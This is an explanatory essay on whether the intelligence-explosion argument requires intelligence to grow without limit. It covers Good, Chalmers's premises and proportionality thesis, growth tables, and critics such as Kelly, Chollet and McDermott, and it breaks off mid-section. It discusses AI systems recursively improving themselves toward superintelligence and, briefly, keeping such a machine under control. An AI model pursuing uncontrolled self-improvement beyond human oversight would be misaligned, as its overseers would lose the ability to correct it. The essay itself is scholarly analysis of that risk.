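# Does the intelligence explosion argument depend on problem-solving ability growing without limit?

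## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is said to grow?

An intelligence explosion would be a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above human level, caused by machines helping to design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. For decades it appeared mostly in science fiction and on internet forums, before philosophers, economists and AI companies took it up.

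Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if machines went from roughly human ability to something far beyond it within months, society would have little chance to learn from the faults of the systems in between. Many writers call an intelligence explosion "the singularity". Some use that term more loosely, for any runaway technological change, and others more strictly, for speed and intelligence going to infinity, but Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes its core meaning to be the explosion that Good described.

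### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

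Good's original argument is brief and skips some steps, which Chalmers fills in. Suppose people build a machine, AI-1, that is better than they are at designing machines. AI-1 can then design a more intelligent machine than any people could have designed. Since people designed AI-1, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, AI-2. Because AI-2 is more intelligent, it is also a better designer, and it can produce an AI-3 that AI-1 could not have produced. If every machine in the chain does what it is capable of, each is more intelligent than the last.

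Even if each machine in the chain is better than its designer, an explosion does not necessarily follow. Each improvement could be small or take a long time to design, so ability could rise at every step and still grow slowly, or approach a level it never passes.

Good's definition compares the machine with a single person, but large teams design modern AI systems, using software, instruments and a large body of published research. A machine could outthink each member of such a team and still be worse than the team at designing AI systems.

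The machine in Good's 1965 paper has equipment as well as intelligence. It has a large electronic computer "at its beck and call" and an expensive information-retrieval installation, and Good imagined it improving itself "by acquiring new equipment". Until such a machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership.

The weakest part of Good's paper is probably the step from human-level machines to more intelligent ones. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for the doubling. He also thought it more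 probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the year 2000. That forecast was wrong, but this counts against his timing more than his reasoning, since his argument that machines would design better machines doesn't depend on when the first one is built.

### Four things that could grow

People in this debate use "intelligence" for at least four different quantities, and one can rise while the others stand still.

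One thing said to grow is individual cognitive capacity, which is what a single mind can work out without its tools or its society. A chess player uses it when she finds a forced win in her head, without a book or a computer.

Another thing said to grow is what an agent can achieve with the help of tools and institutions. A bookkeeper with a spreadsheet can do sums in a minute that would have taken Isaac Newton days, but this doesn't show that the bookkeeper has the better brain. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, call this wider ability to solve problems "techne".

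Speed of thought is also different from intelligence. A lawyer of average ability who thought a hundred times faster would finish a hundred days' work on a brief in one day, but the brief would be no better argued. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, and distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". His example of a speed explosion comes from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. If this continued forever, the infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. The researchers would think faster but be no more intelligent.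 Chalmers adds that physical limits would cut the series short, and Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

The last quantity is the number of minds at work. An insurance company can handle claims from an entire country because it employs thousands of clerks, even if none of them is brilliant. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* treats corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence. For AI, this number could grow very quickly, because copying a program costs little and each copy keeps everything the original has learned. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, estimates that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough in principle to run ten billion AI instances for every one that can run today.

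The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar classification in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, he distinguished speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster; collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects and improves with more members or better organisation; and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. His classification has no separate category for tools, which Jebari and Lundborg care about most.

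These distinctions affect what a model of an explosion can show. Ord points out that much recent modelling tracks how efficiently AI systems use their computers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. Ord calls runaway growth of this kind a "labour explosion", and he thinks nobody has yet properly modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

### The loop and its destination

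Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then become better at improving AI systems. If an AI system strengthens a chess program, the loop stops there, because the chess program does no research. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with defining the concept by whether an improvement increases the capacity to improve, rather than just raising scores on some task.

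An intelligence explosion can involve more than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, with the gains from one round feeding the next. Ord uses a broader definition, which includes cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that standard, the loop is already running. His examples include AI systems that help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

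Recursive self-improvement is a mechanism, and an intelligence explosion is one of several things it might produce. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even a demonstrated gain in the ability to improve over a few generations of systems does not imply that progress will keep accelerating.

An intelligence explosion is supposed to lead to superintelligence, AI far above the best human in nearly every cognitive task. Chalmers requires such a system to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues instead require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the year because human ability depends partly on tools, which keep improving. Otherwise the standard would keep rising, and in the extreme case people could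 match any superintelligence by building one first and giving it the problem.

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes days to a few years, and a gradual one takes decades. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Chalmers claims only that superintelligence would come within decades of AI that exceeds the best human, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. A gradual takeoff would therefore fit his conclusion, though few people would call it an explosion.

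### Three kinds of growth

Suppose some capacity starts at 1 and has doubled after one step. Here are three ways it might go on.

| Growth | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Super-exponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each time, so the percentage gain shrinks, here from 100% to 50% to 33%. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each time, here two, so the percentage gain stays at 100%. In super-exponential growth, the percentage gain keeps rising. The bottom row multiplies by two, then three, then four, for gains of 100%, 200% and 300%.

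Modellers often write this as one equation. If *A* is the capacity, its rate of increase is *k* × *A*^*r*, where *k* is a constant and *r* sets how strongly the present level feeds further growth. With *r* = 0, the level doesn't affect the rate, so growth is linear. With *r* = 1, doubling the capacity doubles the rate of increase, so growth is exponential. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Above 1, growth is super-exponential and also singular, meaning that *A* would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation continued to hold.

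The three rows are identical after one step, and real data are similarly hard to interpret early on. AI may speed up research while new advances also become harder to find, and Genewein and colleagues note that it is hard to measure early on which effect is stronger. Growth that looks explosive may also be the lower half of an S-shaped curve that later flattens out.

The shape of the growth curve does not determine how long a takeoff lasts. Suppose superintelligence lies ten doublings above human level. Exponential growth gets there in ten months if the doubling time is one month, which is a fast takeoff, but takes fifty years if the doubling time is five years.

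The shape of the growth also depends on the scale used to measure it. Counted in doublings instead of units, the exponential row reads 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is linear. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is a rescaled one on which it does not, so the argument needs a measure that fits our ordinary sense of how far apart two minds are. Speed and numbers mostly avoid this problem because they have natural units, such as operations per second or copies running. Individual cognitive capacity, which "intelligence explosion" most naturally brings to mind, has no such unit.

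### The critics' charge

Good, who started the debate, thought the explosion would naturally follow the creation of the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into numbered premises that opponents can accept or deny individually. Bostrom made fast takeoff a large part of the case that AI could threaten human survival. Yudkowsky developed the idea of recursive self-improvement and has long defended the possibility of an explosion against critics.

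François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, criticized the idea in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Jebari and Lundborg argue that if machines overtake human techne, the transition will probably be "prolonged rather than explosive". The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the assumptions about growth, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counts his 2024 paper among the sceptical analyses that find such assumptions insufficiently supported.

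Ord, who has worked out the mathematics of the most explosive cases, doesn't belong to a camp. He thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, according to a summary of his July interview with Wiblin (2026).

Critics mainly object that the argument assumes one general ability that sits in one mind and can rise without limit. Chollet calls this a "brain in jar", a phrase Yudkowsky quotes and disputes in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). If the objection is fair, Good's reasoning shifts from the first of the four quantities to the second by starting with a cleverer mind and ending with everything that human beings achieve together, using tools and knowledge built up over centuries.

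The argument may not need to assume that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers, for example, offers a version that doesn't. If a version assumes only many minds of ordinary ability, or minds that improve only as fast as their tools do, it is unclear whether the growth it predicts would still be explosive.

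## Does the argument need intelligence to grow without limit?

Critics of the intelligence explosion often say its supporters must assume unlimited growth. Good's paragraph doesn't settle whether the critics are right, because it claims only that human intelligence would be "left far behind". Chalmers split the argument into premises, so we can check whether each one requires intelligence to grow without limit.

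### The premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

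Here, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. A ceiling on intelligence would not count as a defeater, because it would mean that the systems lacked this capacity. The condition therefore does not protect the argument from the critics' objection.

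Line 1 is the equivalence premise, and its main support is brain emulation. The argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be AI. Chalmers also argued that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have it, should manage it much faster. He gave this evolutionary argument a secondary role in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper. One reason, which came from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, was that intelligence may evolve so rarely that humans owe theirs to extraordinary luck, and where it failed to evolve there is nobody to notice. Both arguments concern only human-level machines, so they would still hold if human intelligence were the highest possible.

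Line 2, the extension premise, depends on what Chalmers calls an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible because, as he points out, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is similarly limited, since beyond a certain point copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. The extension premise does require that intelligence can exceed the human level, but only slightly, because AI+ only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

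That leaves line 3, the amplification premise, which covers the increase in ability from slightly better than any human to far better. If the argument assumes unlimited growth anywhere, it does so in this premise.

### The proportionality thesis

The case for the amplification premise is Good's chain of machines with one addition. Call the first AI+ in the chain AI-1, and call its designer, whether a human or a machine, AI-0. The gap in intelligence between the two is δ (the Greek letter delta). Chalmers then stipulates that every later machine in the chain must beat its own designer by at least δ. His reasoning has three steps:

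- If there is AI+, there is an AI-1.
- Whenever a machine AI-*n* exists, it will create an AI-(*n*+1), absent defeaters.
- If the chain runs through every *n*, some machine in it will be AI++.

This is a mathematical induction, a form of proof that establishes a starting case and a rule for getting from each case to the next. The starting case is true by definition, but the rule is doubtful because it requires every machine in the chain to be able to make a full-sized improvement.

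This is supposed to follow from the proportionality thesis, the premise that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI-1 is 10% more intelligent than AI-0. By the thesis, the best machine AI-1 can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best AI-0 can design. Since AI-0 was able to design AI-1, AI-1 can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to that machine.

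The speed of growth depends on whether δ is a fixed amount or a fixed percentage. If each machine beats its designer by a tenth of the human level, intelligence grows linearly (1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on) and takes 990 generations to reach 100 times the human level. If each machine is 10% better than its designer, it takes 49. Chalmers notes that repeated fixed gains might not add up to superintelligence on every scale, and he suggests treating δ as a ratio to avoid the problem.

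He also names three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, beyond which no more intelligent machine is possible. Returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain allows only a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Or a more intelligent machine might be no better at designing machines.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of these structural problems. He replies that small differences between designers can produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that a modest advantage in ability can have enormous results, but the thesis is about how intelligent the designed system is, and Turing's machines were nowhere near as intelligent as Turing.

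A parody of Good's argument shows how much depends on the thesis. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that the argument about designing machines may also apply to teaching people, and Chalmers developed the remark into an argument in his 2012 reply. He defines a superteacher as someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that it fails because a teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the capacity of the pupils' brains sets a limit. Defenders of the original argument must claim that machine design differs from teaching in these respects. It may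 well differ, since a designer can change a machine's hardware and a teacher can't change a pupil's brain, but this is a further claim about machines that doesn't follow from the form of the argument.

### A chain with an end

Read literally, the induction does imply unlimited growth, so the critics have support in the text. It covers every *n*, and each machine is more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount, so the chain would eventually pass any given level.

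But the conclusion doesn't need a chain that long, and Chalmers says one might reasonably doubt whether the thesis holds for all possible systems "and all the way to infinity". He offers two restrictions. The first applies the thesis only to a certain class of systems. The argument requires only some type of machine that people can build at the AI+ level and that can always produce a better machine of the same type. If the thesis fails for brain emulations but holds for some kind of learning system, the chain can run through the learning systems.

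The other restriction is on the number of steps. The thesis has to hold only while *n* is below some number *k*, provided that *k* improvements are enough for superintelligence. Chalmers uses 100 as his example of *k*. In a related version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence, he calculates that a hundredfold increase in a capacity takes log 100 ÷ log δ generations if each generation multiplies the capacity by δ. That is 7 generations if each one doubles the capacity, 49 if each adds 10%, and 463 if each adds 1%. Once superintelligence is reached, the conclusion holds even if intelligence stops growing in the next generation.

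This fits the way Chalmers uses the word "singularity". He distinguishes loose, strict and core senses, and speed and intelligence go to infinity only in the strict one. He illustrates the strict sense by combining the speed explosion with the intelligence explosion. Suppose that two years of work, as the machines experience them, are always enough to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years of calendar time, as in the speed explosion alone, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. Chalmers grants that physical limits rule this out.

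His "core" sense of the word "singularity" is more moderate. It refers to an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything diverges to infinity. This is the only sense in which he argues that there will be a singularity.

Other writers on both sides set finite targets too. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky described the strong form of Good's idea as a rapid ascent that creates minds "orders of magnitude more powerful than human" before it reaches physical limits. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, who rejects the hypothesis, lists its three components without mentioning infinity: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history.

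Much of the confusion probably comes from the word "singularity", which mathematicians use for a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that there is no theoretical basis for expecting a literal one. The doubling time of machine intelligence would have to shrink to zero, and even faster-than-exponential growth doesn't usually do this. Ord likewise identifies a neglected class of growth rates that are faster than exponential but never become infinite at a finite date. Felten's point is a good reason to drop the word "singularity", but it doesn't count against the core sense, which a very large finite increase would satisfy.

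### Ceilings and slow climbs

Some arithmetic shows that the argument depends little on unlimited growth. Suppose human intelligence is 1 and superintelligence starts at 100. The threshold is arbitrary, and intelligence has no agreed unit, but any fixed multiple of the human level would lead to the same conclusion. The table compares four patterns of improvement, each starting with a gain of 10%.

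| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 49 generations | Ceiling | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 | 107 | None | 49 |
| Each gain is 99% of the last (10%, 9.9%, 9.8%…) | 2.5 | 42 | About 17,000 | 65 |
| Each gain is half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%…) | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.21 | Never |
| 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%…) | 1.33 | 1.55 | None | About 6 × 10^19 |

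The top row is the proportionality thesis at work. A steady 10% compounds, and the 49th generation passes the target.

In the row below it, the thesis is false. Returns diminish in every generation, and intelligence can never exceed about 17,000 times the human level. But the target is far below that ceiling, and the chain reaches it only 16 generations later than it would without diminishing returns. So superintelligence requires neither unlimited growth nor strict proportionality.

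The chain fails completely if each gain is half the one before, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. If the first gain is 10%, the total never exceeds 20%, or about 21% with compounding, however many generations follow. Machines would become somewhat more intelligent than people and stay that way, so there would be AI+ but no AI++.

The gains in the bottom row start at 10% and then 5%, as in the halving pattern, but later gains shrink more slowly, which is enough to remove the ceiling. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number, and the level of intelligence rises without limit along with it. But reaching a level of 100 takes around sixty billion billion generations. At one generation per second, that is nearly two trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Unlimited growth is therefore not sufficient for an explosion either,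 since an opponent could grant that intelligence has no limit and still deny, on this pattern, that there will ever be an explosion.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Chalmers's argument by pointing to existing trends. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which psychologists call the Flynn effect, and human culture keeps developing. Hanson argued that these processes would lead to arbitrarily high intelligence if left alone, so the conclusion that there will be superintelligence is too weak to be interesting. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored how long this would take. At three points a decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might bring them to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

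The table also leaves out time. Forty-nine generations take about four years if each lasts a month, and about half a century if each lasts a year. The proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes, so Chalmers needs a separate premise to get from "eventually" to "soon after". He suggests that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so that later steps will take less time than the step from humans to AI+.

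### The critics who find a hidden infinity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, may be the best-known critic to say that the argument assumes unlimited intelligence. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) lists five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI, and the fourth is that "Intelligence can be expanded without limit". He considers belief in an infinite scale of intelligence essential to the idea of a superhuman intelligence, especially one that keeps improving itself. He finds no evidence for such a scale and argues that every other physical dimension is finite, as far as scientists know. For example, temperature has a maximum and a minimum, and speed has a maximum. He concludes that reason is probably finite too.

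Even if he is right about that, we can't infer how far we are from a limit just from knowing that it exists. The maximum speed is the speed of light, which is about thirty million times the speed of a good sprinter.

Yudkowsky calls this mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". It is one of the fallacies listed in *Harmless supernova*, a page on LessWrong, the forum he founded. The page describes someone who reasons that a supernova can't have infinite energy, because that would violate the laws of physics, and that a flame-retardant jumpsuit will therefore be enough protection. A supernova's energy is finite, but it is more than enough to destroy a person in a jumpsuit. Growth in intelligence can likewise be finite and still be an explosion.

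Kelly also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us", or is not just a short distance above us. This is a better question, and the supernova example doesn't answer it. If the limit were 1.21 on the scale in the table, he would be right about superintelligence, even if he had described his opponents' premise badly.

Kelly says in his own essay that a calculator is a "genius in math" and that Google's memory is already beyond ours. So in arithmetic and recall, at least, humans are nowhere near the limit. He would reply that these are separate abilities with separate limits, and that no single machine will beat people at all of them. That reply rests on his view that intelligence isn't one thing, which is a different and stronger objection.

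Humans may also be a poor guide to where the limits of intelligence lie, because a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre does not. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that sceptics such as Kelly confuse the constraints on evolved minds with constraints on intelligence in general. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, another post from Princeton's CITP, also finds Kelly's arguments unconvincing. It describes the singularity as "not imminent" but considers it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

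Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, tried to derive a limit from the theory of computation. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claims that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve fairly quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, just as it is easier to see that a large jigsaw puzzle is finished than to finish it. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nobody has proved whether P = NP, but most computer scientists believe that the two classes are different.

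McDermott's reasoning depends on his definition of an extendible method. Each round of improvement must yield a program that can quickly solve all the solvable problems of a certain size in one of the hardest parts of NP, and the size must increase with each round. Roughly speaking, such a method could solve a problem of any size after enough rounds, which would make P equal to NP. Since P probably doesn't equal NP, such a method probably doesn't exist.

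Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who then worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, replied in a book chapter that Muehlhauser quoted on the LessWrong thread *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers*. They agree that P and NP are probably different, but argue that an intelligence explosion only requires a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. The program doesn't have to solve every problem in some class quickly, which humans can't do either. For example, a computer that plans delivery routes faces the same mathematical problem as a dispatcher who plans them by hand, but it finds much better routes. Muehlhauser reports that he sent the rebuttal to McDermott, who agreed with it.

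McDermott also objected, in his commentary on the original paper, that a series of increases can go on forever and still approach a limit if each increase is exponentially smaller than the last, as in the halving row of the table. Chalmers answers that his definitions rule out such a series because every machine must beat its designer by at least δ. He is right about the definitions, so McDermott should have challenged the premise that there will always be a next machine in the chain, which is false if gains keep shrinking this way. On extendible methods, Chalmers replies that he needs them only for the small step from AI to AI+, where "small finite extendibility is enough". He expects later systems to find new methods.

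The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord proposed a different limit. Computability theory distinguishes ordinary computers from hypothetical machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can solve in any amount of time. Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create these more powerful machines, so a chain that begins with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. Chalmers accepts for the sake of argument that humans are also in the ordinary class. He replies that this class includes everything from mice to apes to Einstein, and that nothing suggests Einstein was close to the top of it. Bringsjord's limit may be real, but it doesn't undermine the intelligence explosion argument.

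### How high the ceiling is, and what the steps cost

The replies to Kelly, McDermott and Bringsjord all show only that a ceiling is compatible with an explosion. An explosion still needs a ceiling far above the human level and steps towards it that remain feasible. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter who accepted the rebuttal of McDermott's theorem noticed that it didn't settle whether these conditions hold. McDermott had also complained that Chalmers never showed existing methods to be "extendible enough", and the rebuttal didn't address that complaint.

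Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is even possible. He argues instead that it is likely, because the space of possible computations is vast, evolution explored only a small part of it, and it would be extremely surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the best that can exist. This argument is persuasive against Kelly's suggestion that humans might be the maximum, but it is much less informative about how far above humans the ceiling is. Evolution could have stopped short of a ceiling at twice the human level or one at a million times the human level, and only the higher ceiling leaves room for superintelligence.

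The resources each step requires are harder to judge, and they can prevent an explosion even where there is plenty of room for improvement. When Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading advocate of the singularity, for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that it improves by levels, each requiring an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of the algorithms. Exponential progress in those inputs therefore adds levels at a steady rate, which Kelly thought was almost the opposite of an explosion. If levels are the right unit, he was right that this progress doesn't accelerate. For example, if each level required ten times as much computing as the one before, a tenfold increase in computing every year would add only one level a year, even if the levels went on forever. Progress would accelerate only if each new level made the machines so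 much better at research that they reached the next level in less time than the last one took, despite needing more resources.

The proportionality thesis assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

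Chalmers argues that even if human algorithms were already close to the best possible, faster hardware and larger numbers of thinkers could still produce something near AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would think more than a hundred million times as fast as a person and do the work of hundreds of people at once, though none of its separate lines of thought would have to be more intelligent than a gifted physicist's. Chalmers thinks the gap between us and such a being would be at least as great as that between a dog and a human, if not quite as great as that between a mouse and a human.

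## Does the argument need a single general intelligence?

Good's chain of machines seems to require that intelligence be a single quantity, which each machine has more of than its designer. Chalmers assumed this in his premises. He treated the assumption as a simplification, and many critics think it is false. If a mind is only a collection of separate skills, it is unclear what would grow in an intelligence explosion.

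### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet made this objection in his 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which also circulates under another title, as in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He attacks a version of Good's scenario that begins with a "seed AI", a machine slightly better than humans at general problem-solving. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet said his first reason for questioning the scenario was that it relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

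In December 2017, MIRI published Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage reply to Chollet's essay. Yudkowsky argues that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't try to prove that one will happen.

Part of their dispute is about culture and tools, where Chollet thinks most human problem-solving ability lies. The other part is about his claim that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He thinks a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem proves this.

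### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem in 1997. They proved, roughly, that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

For example, suppose you watch two coin flips and have to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three flips. Whatever the first two flips are, one sequence continues with heads and another with tails. If all eight sequences count equally, any rule for predicting the third flip, however clever, is right in exactly four of them. For longer sequences, any rule for predicting the last flip is likewise right in exactly half.

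Chollet infers that intelligence only makes sense relative to a specific problem. He thinks octopuses and humans are each good at the problem of being their own species. He doubts that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, because the brain comes with built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it has much bearing on real minds. Counting every sequence equally amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future. Under that assumption, you should still think heads and tails are equally likely after a thousand heads in a row, although in our world the coin is almost certainly biased. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the theorem trivial and thinks that citing it to establish limits on AI is "not a promising sign".

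### Three ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky explains what he means by generality with a series of coin-flip predictors.

The least general predictor gives heads a 73% chance whatever it has observed. It is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but it can't learn anything about other coins.

Laplace's rule of succession does learn. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). This is 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about two thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. For the 73% coin, its estimate is probably near three quarters within a dozen flips and close to 73% after a couple of hundred.

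A person can also notice the order of the flips. If a coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails in that order, the chance of heads given by Laplace's rule approaches one in three, but a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every flip.

The table gives the percentage of flips each predictor gets right in the long run if it always bets on the more likely side. The table assumes the person goes by the frequency of heads when there is no pattern to find.

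| Coin | Fixed 73% guess | Laplace's rule | Person who spots patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heads 7% of the time | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeating | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A fair coin makes every sequence equally likely, so no predictor has any advantage in the bottom row, as the no-free-lunch theorem says. In the other rows, each predictor does at least as well as the one to its left, and sometimes much better. The more general predictors have only a small disadvantage, which is the time they need to learn what the fixed guess already assumes.

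Yudkowsky ranks people as less general than Solomonoff induction, an idealised learning method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to patterns from shorter programs. No ordinary computer could carry it out, but it shows that a learner could be more general than we are.

Yudkowsky is less sure that people could learn to control an octopus's body directly. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed guess and never adapt, or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which starts at 73% but can move to a different estimate after enough flips. Either way, he thinks people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. People have also walked on the Moon, which an octopus can't do, although evolution prepared neither species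 for it.

I think this disposes of the theorem as an objection.

It does not show, though, that general learning would lead to an explosion. Yudkowsky offers only an informal ranking of learners that are far apart, and the coin example does not imply that a better predictor is also better at designing predictors.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The same dispute arose again in December 2025, between two prominent people in AI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he thinks people are bad at because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

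Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

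LeCun and three co-authors answered a few months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory doesn't matter, because real brains have little of either. Brains can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and people don't notice the ones they can't. They add that a system with finite energy can't do well at infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each would shrink towards zero.

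Both sides therefore accept that finite minds specialise, and much of their remaining disagreement is about the word "general". Neither position rules out an intelligence explosion. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important, and they expect specialised systems to beat general ones. If they are right, an AI that specialises in AI research could be especially good at it, and the loop depends on that skill.

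### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers had already worked out a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It uses two capacities, which he calls *G* and *H*.

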